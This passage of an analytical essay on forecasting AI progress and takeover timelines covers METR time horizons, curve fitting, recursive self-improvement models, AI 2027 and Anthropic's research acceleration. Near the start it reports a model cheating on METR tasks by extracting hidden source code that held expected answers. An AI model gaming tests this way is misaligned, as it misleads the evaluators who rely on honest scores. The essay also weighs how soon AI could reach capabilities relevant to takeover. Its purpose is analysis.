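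METR's (2026) result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a different weakness, because it depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating. On some tasks the model exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
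|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The lowest and highest are at least 4.6 doublings apart, so at 88.6 days per doubling, the choice of scoring rule alone can change the estimate by more than a year of progress.

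Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in their November 2026 update. They can now measure longer time horizons, but most of the human completion times for the new tasks are still estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. A working month is about two doublings beyond a 40-hour week, so at that pace a model would reach it around April 2027, some seven months after Astra's release in September 2026.

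### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even an accurate time horizon only describes the kind of task in the test. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial, and its human testers too few and too unrepresentative, to show much about whether AI will replace skilled workers. A computer can score almost all the tasks. Few involve scarce resources or carry a penalty for mistakes, and none involves working with other people or AI agents.

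METR accepts much of this. It says AI agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. But it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though they start from different levels. This suggests that the growth rate may carry over to other work better than the time horizon itself does.

Using evidence from inside AI companies, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 41 and 33 times greater, respectively.

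Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the trend line has the wrong slope for this kind of work as well as the wrong starting point. A constant gap of that size would matter less. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would reach each level about 18 months after the benchmark.

The results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are more mixed. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. But in October they still reached the 80% success rate that Naam uses only on tasks of about a quarter of an hour, so they failed fairly often even on short tasks. A forecaster who cares about occasional successes, such as a research breakthrough, will see more progress in these data than one who cares about unsupervised reliability.

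### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Brooks's iPod storage grew steadily until it stopped. A logistic curve allows for this by including a ceiling. If *E* is the value on an exponential curve and *L* is the ceiling, the matching logistic curve is

```
logistic value = E / (1 + E/L)
```

While *E* is small compared with *L*, the denominator is close to one and the two curves are nearly identical. The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1% below the exponential when it reaches 1% of the ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches 50%.

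The table compares an exponential trend, which has reached 16 hours, with two logistic curves. One curve has a ceiling of 167 hours and the other a ceiling of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The ceilings are only illustrations.

| Doublings from now | Exponential | Ceiling of 167 hours | Ceiling of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 hour | 0.99 hours | 1.00 hour |
| −2 | 4 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.0 hours |
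| 0 | 16 hours | 14.6 hours | 15.9 hours |
| +2 | 64 hours | 46 hours | 62 hours |
| +4 | 256 hours | 101 hours | 227 hours |
| +6 | 1,024 hours | 144 hours | 677 hours |
| +8 | 4,096 hours | 160 hours | 1,344 hours |

The three curves differ by less than 10% up to the present. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from less than half its best estimate to more than five times that estimate, so measurements this imprecise could not tell the curves apart. Eight doublings later, the highest value is 25 times the lowest.

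METR says it did not fit a logistic curve partly because tiny changes in the early data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. It found that an exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR has seen no sign of growth slowing. That is a good reason to use the exponential for the next doubling or two, but it is very little evidence about the eighth, because the data would look the same if the ceiling were a working month. Growth could also accelerate, for instance if AI systems speed up AI research.

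Someone who expects the trend to level off has the same difficulty. The measurements can't show where the ceiling is, so a sceptic who names one needs a separate reason for it, such as a shortage of chips or money.

### How fast forecast errors grow

In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how much confidence to place in an exponential forecast. They studied the costs of 53 technologies and treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift. In this model, the logarithm changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a shock in one year changes the expected cost in every later year.

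A forecaster in this model makes two kinds of error. Suppose the shocks are independent and each has variance *K*². Over the next *τ* years there will be *τ* unknown shocks, and together they have variance *K*²*τ*. The forecaster must also estimate the drift, by averaging *m* past yearly changes. The variance of that average is *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by *τ*, which multiplies its variance by *τ*². Adding the two gives

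```
variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)
```

With five past changes, the part in brackets is 10 for a five-year forecast (5 + 25/5) and 30 for a ten-year forecast (10 + 100/5). Twenty past changes would cut the ten-year figure to 15. When the forecast period is longer than the history, error in the estimated drift contributes more than the future shocks do.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts as of past years, using only the data available at the time, and comparing them with what happened. They had to allow for shocks that are correlated from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger. After they made that correction and scaled for each technology's volatility, the errors for very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution. But they had selected technologies with a clear record of improvement, so their results are less informative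 about those that never took off.

In January 2026, METR's trend line starting in 2024 rested on about two years of data. For a forecast two years ahead, that makes the part of the formula in brackets 4. Seven years of data would reduce it to about 2.6, and the typical error, which scales with its square root, would be a fifth smaller. But the formula assumes that the drift never changes, so a forecaster can't use it to tell whether the pace really increased in 2024.

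In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Farmer and colleagues asked whether technology improves with time or with experience. They tested several proposed laws against data from 62 technologies. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind.

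Wright's law and Moore's law predicted costs almost equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. Suppose a product gets 20% cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every two years. Its cost then falls by 20% every two years, as Moore's law would predict. The two laws' predictions differ only when production stops growing at its usual pace. If growth slows, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly too, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate.

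METR's chart has time on its horizontal axis, so it resembles Moore's law. But companies spent more and more on AI throughout the period it covers. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models. If inputs drive the trend, a forecast of time horizons is partly a forecast of investment, and a funding crisis could slow progress even without a technical limit.

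### A population formula that ended in infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted a formula to estimates of world population going back about two thousand years:

```
population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99
```

This is close to a hyperbola, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Von Foerster and his colleagues justified the curve by arguing that people cooperate against nature, so a larger population should grow faster. As the date approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the predicted population goes to infinity.

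The predicted day came in November 2026, so the whole forecast can now be checked. The table gives the formula's value at the start of each year and the approximate actual population.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
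| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

By 2025 the formula's estimate was nearly twelve times the actual population. For the first thirty years after publication, though, its estimates were if anything too low, and in 1990 it was still within 6% of the actual figure. The error showed up much earlier in the growth rate. In 1990 the formula implied growth of 2.7% a year, while the real population was growing by about 1.8%. Birth rates were falling, and no one could have predicted that from two thousand years of population totals.

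An ordinary exponential would have been far more accurate. Three billion people in 1960, growing at a steady 1.8% a year, would have become about 9.6 billion by 2025, which is only about 17% too high. Most of the original error came from assuming that the growth rate would keep rising.

### Kurzweil's law and his predictions

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea that technological progress accelerates. He argues that evolutionary processes, among which he includes technology, speed up because each stage provides better tools for creating the next, and he calls this the "law of accelerating returns." He accepts that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, but argues that a new one takes over as the old one levels off. In his history of computing, electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, while the amount of computation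 a dollar could buy kept growing.

This is a serious answer to the problem of ceilings, because a trend can continue after one method reaches its limit. But a new method has to be ready in time, and a smooth curve through past replacements doesn't guarantee that the next one will be.

Kurzweil also made many predictions for specific years, which other people can grade. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. He later assessed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 127, or 86%, correct or essentially correct.

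Independent graders were less generous. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to assess them. Their verdicts split about evenly between right and wrong. For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong used 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who judged more than half clearly false. He found the volunteers through LessWrong, a forum where many readers take rapid AI progress seriously, so hostility to Kurzweil probably doesn't explain the low marks.

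Being right about half the time over ten years is respectable when many of the predictions were specific and surprising. The twenty-year record is much weaker. Many of the predictions also depended on more than the trend in computing power. For example, Kurzweil expected keyboards to be rare by 2019 because people would mostly use speech and gestures. Faster chips improved speech recognition, but people kept their keyboards, which no one could have predicted from a graph of computations per dollar.

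His best-known prediction, that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, cannot yet be judged. In 1999 most experts would have considered that date far too early. If it turns out to be about right, he will deserve credit for the date, but his poor record of predicting everyday life in 2019 will still be a reason to distrust his account of what happens afterward.

### When trend lines beat other forecasts

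Trend lines compare better with other forecasting methods than this history might suggest, because those methods also make large errors. Shannon Fye and colleagues compared past technology forecasts in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013) and found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

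Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts more directly with Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. They took forecasts of 2019 costs that experts had made years earlier, and used the two laws to generate their own forecasts from pre-2019 data. The laws' forecasts were generally closer to the actual costs. Nearly all the forecasts, including those from the laws, underestimated how far costs would fall, probably because government policy and growing markets had changed the conditions.

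A forecast of METR's trend also proved too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20, but she had raised her estimate in case progress had sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would exceed about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and if GPT-6 Astra can really do a working week's worth of work, the longest horizon had reached about 40 hours by September.

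These cases support extending a trend line when people have measured the quantity consistently, the forecast covers a shorter period than the data, and the investment and demand behind the trend keep growing. Under those conditions, critics who had only a feeling that the trend couldn't continue have often been wrong. Trend lines do badly when the forecast covers a longer period than the data, when people's behaviour changes, as it did with birth rates, or when the forecaster wants to know about something other than the quantity on the graph.

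Takeover scenarios usually require a time horizon much longer than one working month. Increasing it from a month to a 40-year career, about 80,000 working hours, would require another nine doublings. These would take 2.2 years on METR's fastest trend of January 2026 and 4.8 years on its slowest. Both periods are short for technology forecasting, but the extrapolation goes far beyond any task on which METR has timed a person, and progress could reach a limit that the data don't show at any point along the way.

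## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Some forecasters try to derive the rate of AI progress from its causes, such as computing power, money and research effort. Unlike a trend line, their models can predict a change of pace when one of these causes changes. For takeover scenarios, the most important change would be AI systems taking over the research that improves AI.

### Computing power as the bottleneck

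Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known early model of this kind. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, she treated computing power as the key bottleneck, which let her forecast something measurable.

The model has four parts: the computation that training would take with 2020 methods, the falling price of computation, the increasing amount developers will spend, and algorithmic improvements that reduce the computation needed for a given result.

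Nobody had trained a transformative system, so Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation training one would take. A brain performs perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a person has lived a billion seconds by the age of 32, so the brain has performed roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations by then. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past performed about 10<sup>41</sup>. She put most of her probability on figures in between, for training neural networks of roughly the brain's size, and 10% on the possibility that all these estimates were too low.

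The other three parts close the gap between what training costs and what a developer can pay. Suppose training costs a million times what a developer can pay. If each year a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation, spending grows to 1.5 times as much, and algorithms become 1.3 times as efficient, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 a year and closes in 15 years. If algorithms instead become three times as efficient each year, it closes in less than eight years.

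Cotra's median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. She assumed that something like the machine learning of 2020 would work if developers scaled it up enough. She allowed some chance of a breakthrough that would cut the cost sharply, but her forecast didn't depend on one.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) estimated a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, which made her median about a decade earlier than before. Progress had surprised her, she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and she thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough.

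Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's model with later events. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed. Over ten years, 30% a year compounds to a 14-fold improvement and 200% a year to a 59,000-fold one. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

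### When feedback accelerates progress

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a rate that the forecaster chooses, whoever does the research. Later models make the rate depend on research effort, usually by adapting an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from it too. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, for example how much useful work a developer gets from each unit of computation, and let *R* be research effort. With suitable units,

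```
dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ
```

The exponent *λ* describes how well extra effort turns into progress. It is usually below one, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

```
growth rate = R^λ / A^β
```

If a fixed number of people do the research, *R* stays the same while *A* rises, so growth slows. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so *R* = *cA* for some constant *c*, and

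```
growth rate = c^λ × A^(λ−β)
```

Growth speeds up as the technology improves only if *λ* is greater than *β*. The table shows one case where *λ* is greater, one where it is smaller and one where the two are equal. In each case, the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months.

| Doubling | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.75, β = 0.75 | λ = 0.75, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
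| 5th | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9th | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| 13th | 1.5 months | 12 months | 96 months |

In the left-hand column, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 6.3 years. Von Foerster's population formula also reached infinity in a finite time, and here too the exponents would have to change before the technology became infinite. In the right-hand column, progress slows even though machines do all the research and never stop improving. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow is therefore not guaranteed.

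AI research also requires experiments, which use additional computing power. Suppose that research effort depends equally on software and on a fixed supply of experiments *E*, so that *R* = √(*AE*). The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ/2−β</sup>. With the exponents from the left-hand column, this is *A*<sup>−0.125</sup>, so growth slows instead of accelerating, and each doubling takes 9% longer than the last. If the supply of experiments sets an absolute limit on research, each doubling takes 41% longer.

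In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on both points. They express the balance between effort and difficulty as a number, *r*, which equals *λ*/*β* in the simple case above. Growth accelerates when *r* is greater than one. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

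The limited data on experiments suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They may not have to, because researchers can already learn something about large systems from very small ones, but nobody has shown that this will keep working. Training runs can also last three months or more, which limits how fast one generation of models can follow another. Chan and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI or Anthropic, still think an explosion is plausible enough for governments to prepare for one.

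### Davidson's model, GATE and the tasks left to people

Tom Davidson added feedback to Cotra's framework in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, larger training runs let AI perform a growing share of cognitive tasks. This automation speeds up research on chips and software, and success attracts more investment. His best guess was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of these tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. That estimate depends heavily on how much more computation the hardest tasks take than the easiest fifth. Nobody had measured this, so Davidson guessed about 10,000 times as much.

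Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects a similar account of AI development to a model of the whole economy. Investors decide how much to spend on AI, the spending automates tasks, and automation raises output, which pays for more investment. Users can change the inputs, including one that is a guess but can affect the results a lot.

The input is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. At zero, the tasks cannot replace each other. *GATE* uses 0.61, with an upper value of 0.83. Tadepalli (2026) says in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that modellers base such figures partly on how easily machinery replaces labour across the economy, which may have little to do with AI research.

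Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for the tasks it can do, while a fixed staff of people concentrates on the rest. Tadepalli's formula gives the largest possible increase in research:

```
maximum speedup = (share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1−elasticity))
```

| Elasticity | Half of tasks automated | 90% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.61 | 5.9 times | 370 times |
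| 0.83 | 59 times | 760,000 times |

These are upper limits that no company would reach, because AI labour is limited. But a forecaster who chooses 0.83 instead of zero can get almost any speedup from the same degree of automation.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, built another model in late 2025, in which writing code and choosing good experiments are separate abilities that combine with computing power to produce research. The resulting software makes the next AI systems better at both abilities. Tadepalli criticises this family of models for measuring research as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. That implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

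In his alternative, an explosion requires two conditions. AI must take over new research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold everything up. It must also become more efficient at tasks it can already do, because otherwise a fixed stock of computers is spread over more and more work. Each condition has its own version of *r*, and both must be greater than one.

Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the spread to new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but the uncertainty ranges for both extend well below one. He then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence, and 49% of them led to an explosion, a figure he warns against reading as a probability. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Uncertainty about how fast METR's time horizon grows barely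 affected the result, although people argue about that number far more. The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments and training runs, so it cannot show whether a shortage of computing power for either would prevent an explosion.

### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

A separate forecast by the scenario's team estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of the best engineers faster and more cheaply. One method extrapolated the growth in METR's time horizon until it was long enough for such a coder. Another estimated when AI would master a set of research benchmarks, then added time for the gaps between benchmarks and real work. For the later steps to superintelligence, the team guessed how long human researchers would take and divided by the speedup they expected from AI. A step that takes people four years would take less than ten months at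 five times the speed.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models*. It mainly criticizes a version of the time-horizon method in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows the effect of this assumption if the first doubling takes four and a half months.

| Doublings required | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
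|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| 30 | 135 months | 43 months |

Starting with a time horizon a million times shorter adds 20 doublings, but on the accelerating curve these delay the result by only 14 months. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on today's measurements. According to the critique, the curve also fitted past data poorly, and a graph the authors had circulated did not come from their model.

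Eli Lifland, one of the authors, agreed that several of the specific criticisms were right and revised the model, but he kept the accelerating curve as a possibility. A machine able to do any task that people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure. Lifland also argued that people have to plan around some estimate, and that an imperfect model may be better than none.

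The group's later model gave longer timelines, mainly because the group expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which suggested a takeoff from about mid-2028 to mid-2030. At that point Daniel Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo thought superintelligence would follow about a year later, and Lifland about two.

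By November, thezvi judged in the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration of AI research was several months ahead of the scenario. This does not contradict the earlier grading, which covered many kinds of prediction about 2025, because thezvi was judging only the speed of research at a single company in autumn 2026.

### Measurements from inside Anthropic

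Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed that AI developers should report how much of their research AI performs. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own count, the share of research that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

That index measures who does the work, and the effect on speed could be much smaller or larger. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people moved to the remaining 74%, research would go 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the other tasks, which would raise the figure, but people may struggle to keep up with what it produces. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* says that the company's AI agents spend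 about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on speed. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. The table combines figures from Lorica and from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

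| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. Its September figure was at least 1.5, according to thezvi, and Infobae reports 1.7 for a later model, before METR added newer unreleased models. Anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, without a lasting change of pace.

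METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Employees with access to the most capable internal model claimed much larger gains, reporting that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these informal polls very little weight. In May it had already judged an Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because of the survey's sample size and framing, and because METR had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

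A serious weakness of the assessment is that readers can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Staff at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret some of that evidence. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

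Doubling the pace once is also different from a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues count an acceleration as self-sustaining only if AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. METR's finding doesn't meet that test, because it compares two periods in which both were growing.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt at the test in September. They measured capability on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and calculated that the feedback would sustain itself only if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported working four times as fast with AI after a gain of 16 points. That is a compounded gain of 9% a point, which is too little, and the self-reported figure it is based on is probably too high.

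Small changes to the inputs reverse this result. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the recent return would be about 19%, above the 15% threshold. That threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. They think the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

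### What these models still extrapolate

Feedback models assume that the causes of progress will keep working as they have so far, rather than that progress will continue at its present speed. Forecasters take estimates of *r* from years when people did nearly all the research and apply them to research by machines. Cunningham and colleagues calculate returns by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. This method is exact only while progress is steady, so it becomes less reliable just as an acceleration begins. Tadepalli uses the lengths of 96 tasks that METR timed and assumes that the rest of AI research follows the same pattern, including projects far longer than any of those tasks.

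This model makes a weaker assumption than Cotra's about the kind of technology involved. Any improvement in software can raise *A*, so a completely new method would count as a jump in *A*. But the equations describe smooth growth and can't be used to predict when a jump will come.

Most of the models also assume that people's abilities don't change. *GATE* lets investment respond to progress, but Tadepalli holds constant both the number of human researchers and how much each can do. If implants or drugs made those researchers more productive, the limit on research in his model would rise in proportion, and people doing the tasks AI couldn't yet do would have the greatest effect.

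A takeover would also require abilities that these equations may not cover. Chalmers noted that one ability can grow explosively without others doing so, and Cunningham and colleagues think the narrow skills that improve algorithms are more likely to accelerate first. AI could then improve faster and faster at AI research, mathematics and programming, but only slowly at persuading officials, running factories or commanding an army.

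## Forecasting a change of method

If today's methods can't produce a dangerous machine, a takeover would require a new invention. Nobody can fully describe an invention before making it, because a full description would already be the invention. Forecasters also can't use the feedback models of AI research to predict when it will be made. They can still count how often other technologies have advanced suddenly, estimate the chance of success in the next decade from the past decades of failure, or ask researchers what they expect.

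### Counting past jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last revised substantially in 2020, looks for moments when a technology leapt far ahead of its own trend. The group measures each leap in years of earlier progress:

```
jump in years = (new value − last value) / old yearly progress − years elapsed
```

Suppose a quantity stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early.

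The researchers began with about ninety suggested technologies whose progress might have jumped (AI Impacts, 2019). They ended up with 38 trends, of which 20 contained a jump of at least ten years' progress and 15 contained one of at least a century's. Many of these trends were too ragged to extrapolate with confidence. When the researchers kept only jumps that clearly broke with the past, 12 trends still had one of more than a century. Ten events caused these jumps, including the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons.

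*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates that these large, clear jumps happened at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or 1% per decade. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so the rate is probably too high for technology in general. But it may be too low for a modern technology, because some of the records span thousands of years with very few data points, and most of the jumps came after 1800. Although rare, the jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend.

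The size of a jump also depends on what people measure and which trend they expected. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost of that energy.

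Neither of the two AI trends in the study, the strength of chess programs and error rates in an image-labelling contest, jumped ahead by even ten years of progress at its earlier rate. The neural network AlexNet won the image-labelling contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, but it was only a few years ahead of the trend, which had barely two years of data behind it. The error rate stayed fairly close to its old path even though the field changed its method, so expecting a new method is not automatically a reason to expect a jump.

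Some jumps were foreseeable. In 1945 the fastest aircraft that could carry a weapon across the Atlantic averaged 288 knots. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to get across. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and anyone who followed both could have predicted that the speed record would leap once rockets had the range, as it did in 1957. Forecasters had no comparable trend to follow for nuclear weapons. Grace writes that people seem to have understood these weapons were possible only when a huge project was already worthwhile.

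Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, show that a supposed theoretical limit can be wrong. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material, and a year later a related ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin.

Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends changed pace sharply, and that in 14 of these a change of pace coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

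### What decades of failure imply

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the chance of sunrise is the same every day but unknown, and that all its possible values are equally likely before any observations. These assumptions give a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

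Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies the same rule to a run of failures. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, for no more money. Researchers have pursued it since a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956, so by 2020 they had failed for 64 years. Laplace's rule then gives a 65/66 chance of failing again the next year. Over the 16 years to 2036, nearly all the fractions cancel:

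```
65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80
```

That leaves a 20% chance of success. Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule is absurdly optimistic at the start. Someone who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten.

His remedy is to choose a lower probability for the first year, based on how long other ambitious projects took. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. If the first-year probability is 1/*N* and researchers have failed for *n* years, the simplest version of his formula gives a chance of 1/(*N* + *n*) for the next year. Over the next *m* years it gives

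```
chance of success = m / (N + n + m − 1)
```

The table applies this to 2036, first from 2020 (*n* = 64, *m* = 16) and then from the end of 2026 (*n* = 70, *m* = 10), assuming that nobody has built AGI yet.

| First-year probability | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's central value) | 4.2% | 2.6% |
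| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Every figure fell in the last column because six years passed without AGI. The figures would be the same if AI had made no progress in those years or if a laboratory were a month from success, because the framework excludes evidence about how close researchers are and how fast they are approaching. Davidson lists this among its weaknesses.

Davidson partly compensates by measuring effort in other ways. If each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI systems counts as an attempt, a decade of rapid investment contains many attempts, and the central estimate rises from 4% to 15%. This brings back the assumption about rate, because the method requires a forecast of investment. Davidson's overall estimate, which combines several measures, is 8%, and he considers anything from 1% to 18% plausible. A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI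 timelines*, an explanation of the framework, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to.

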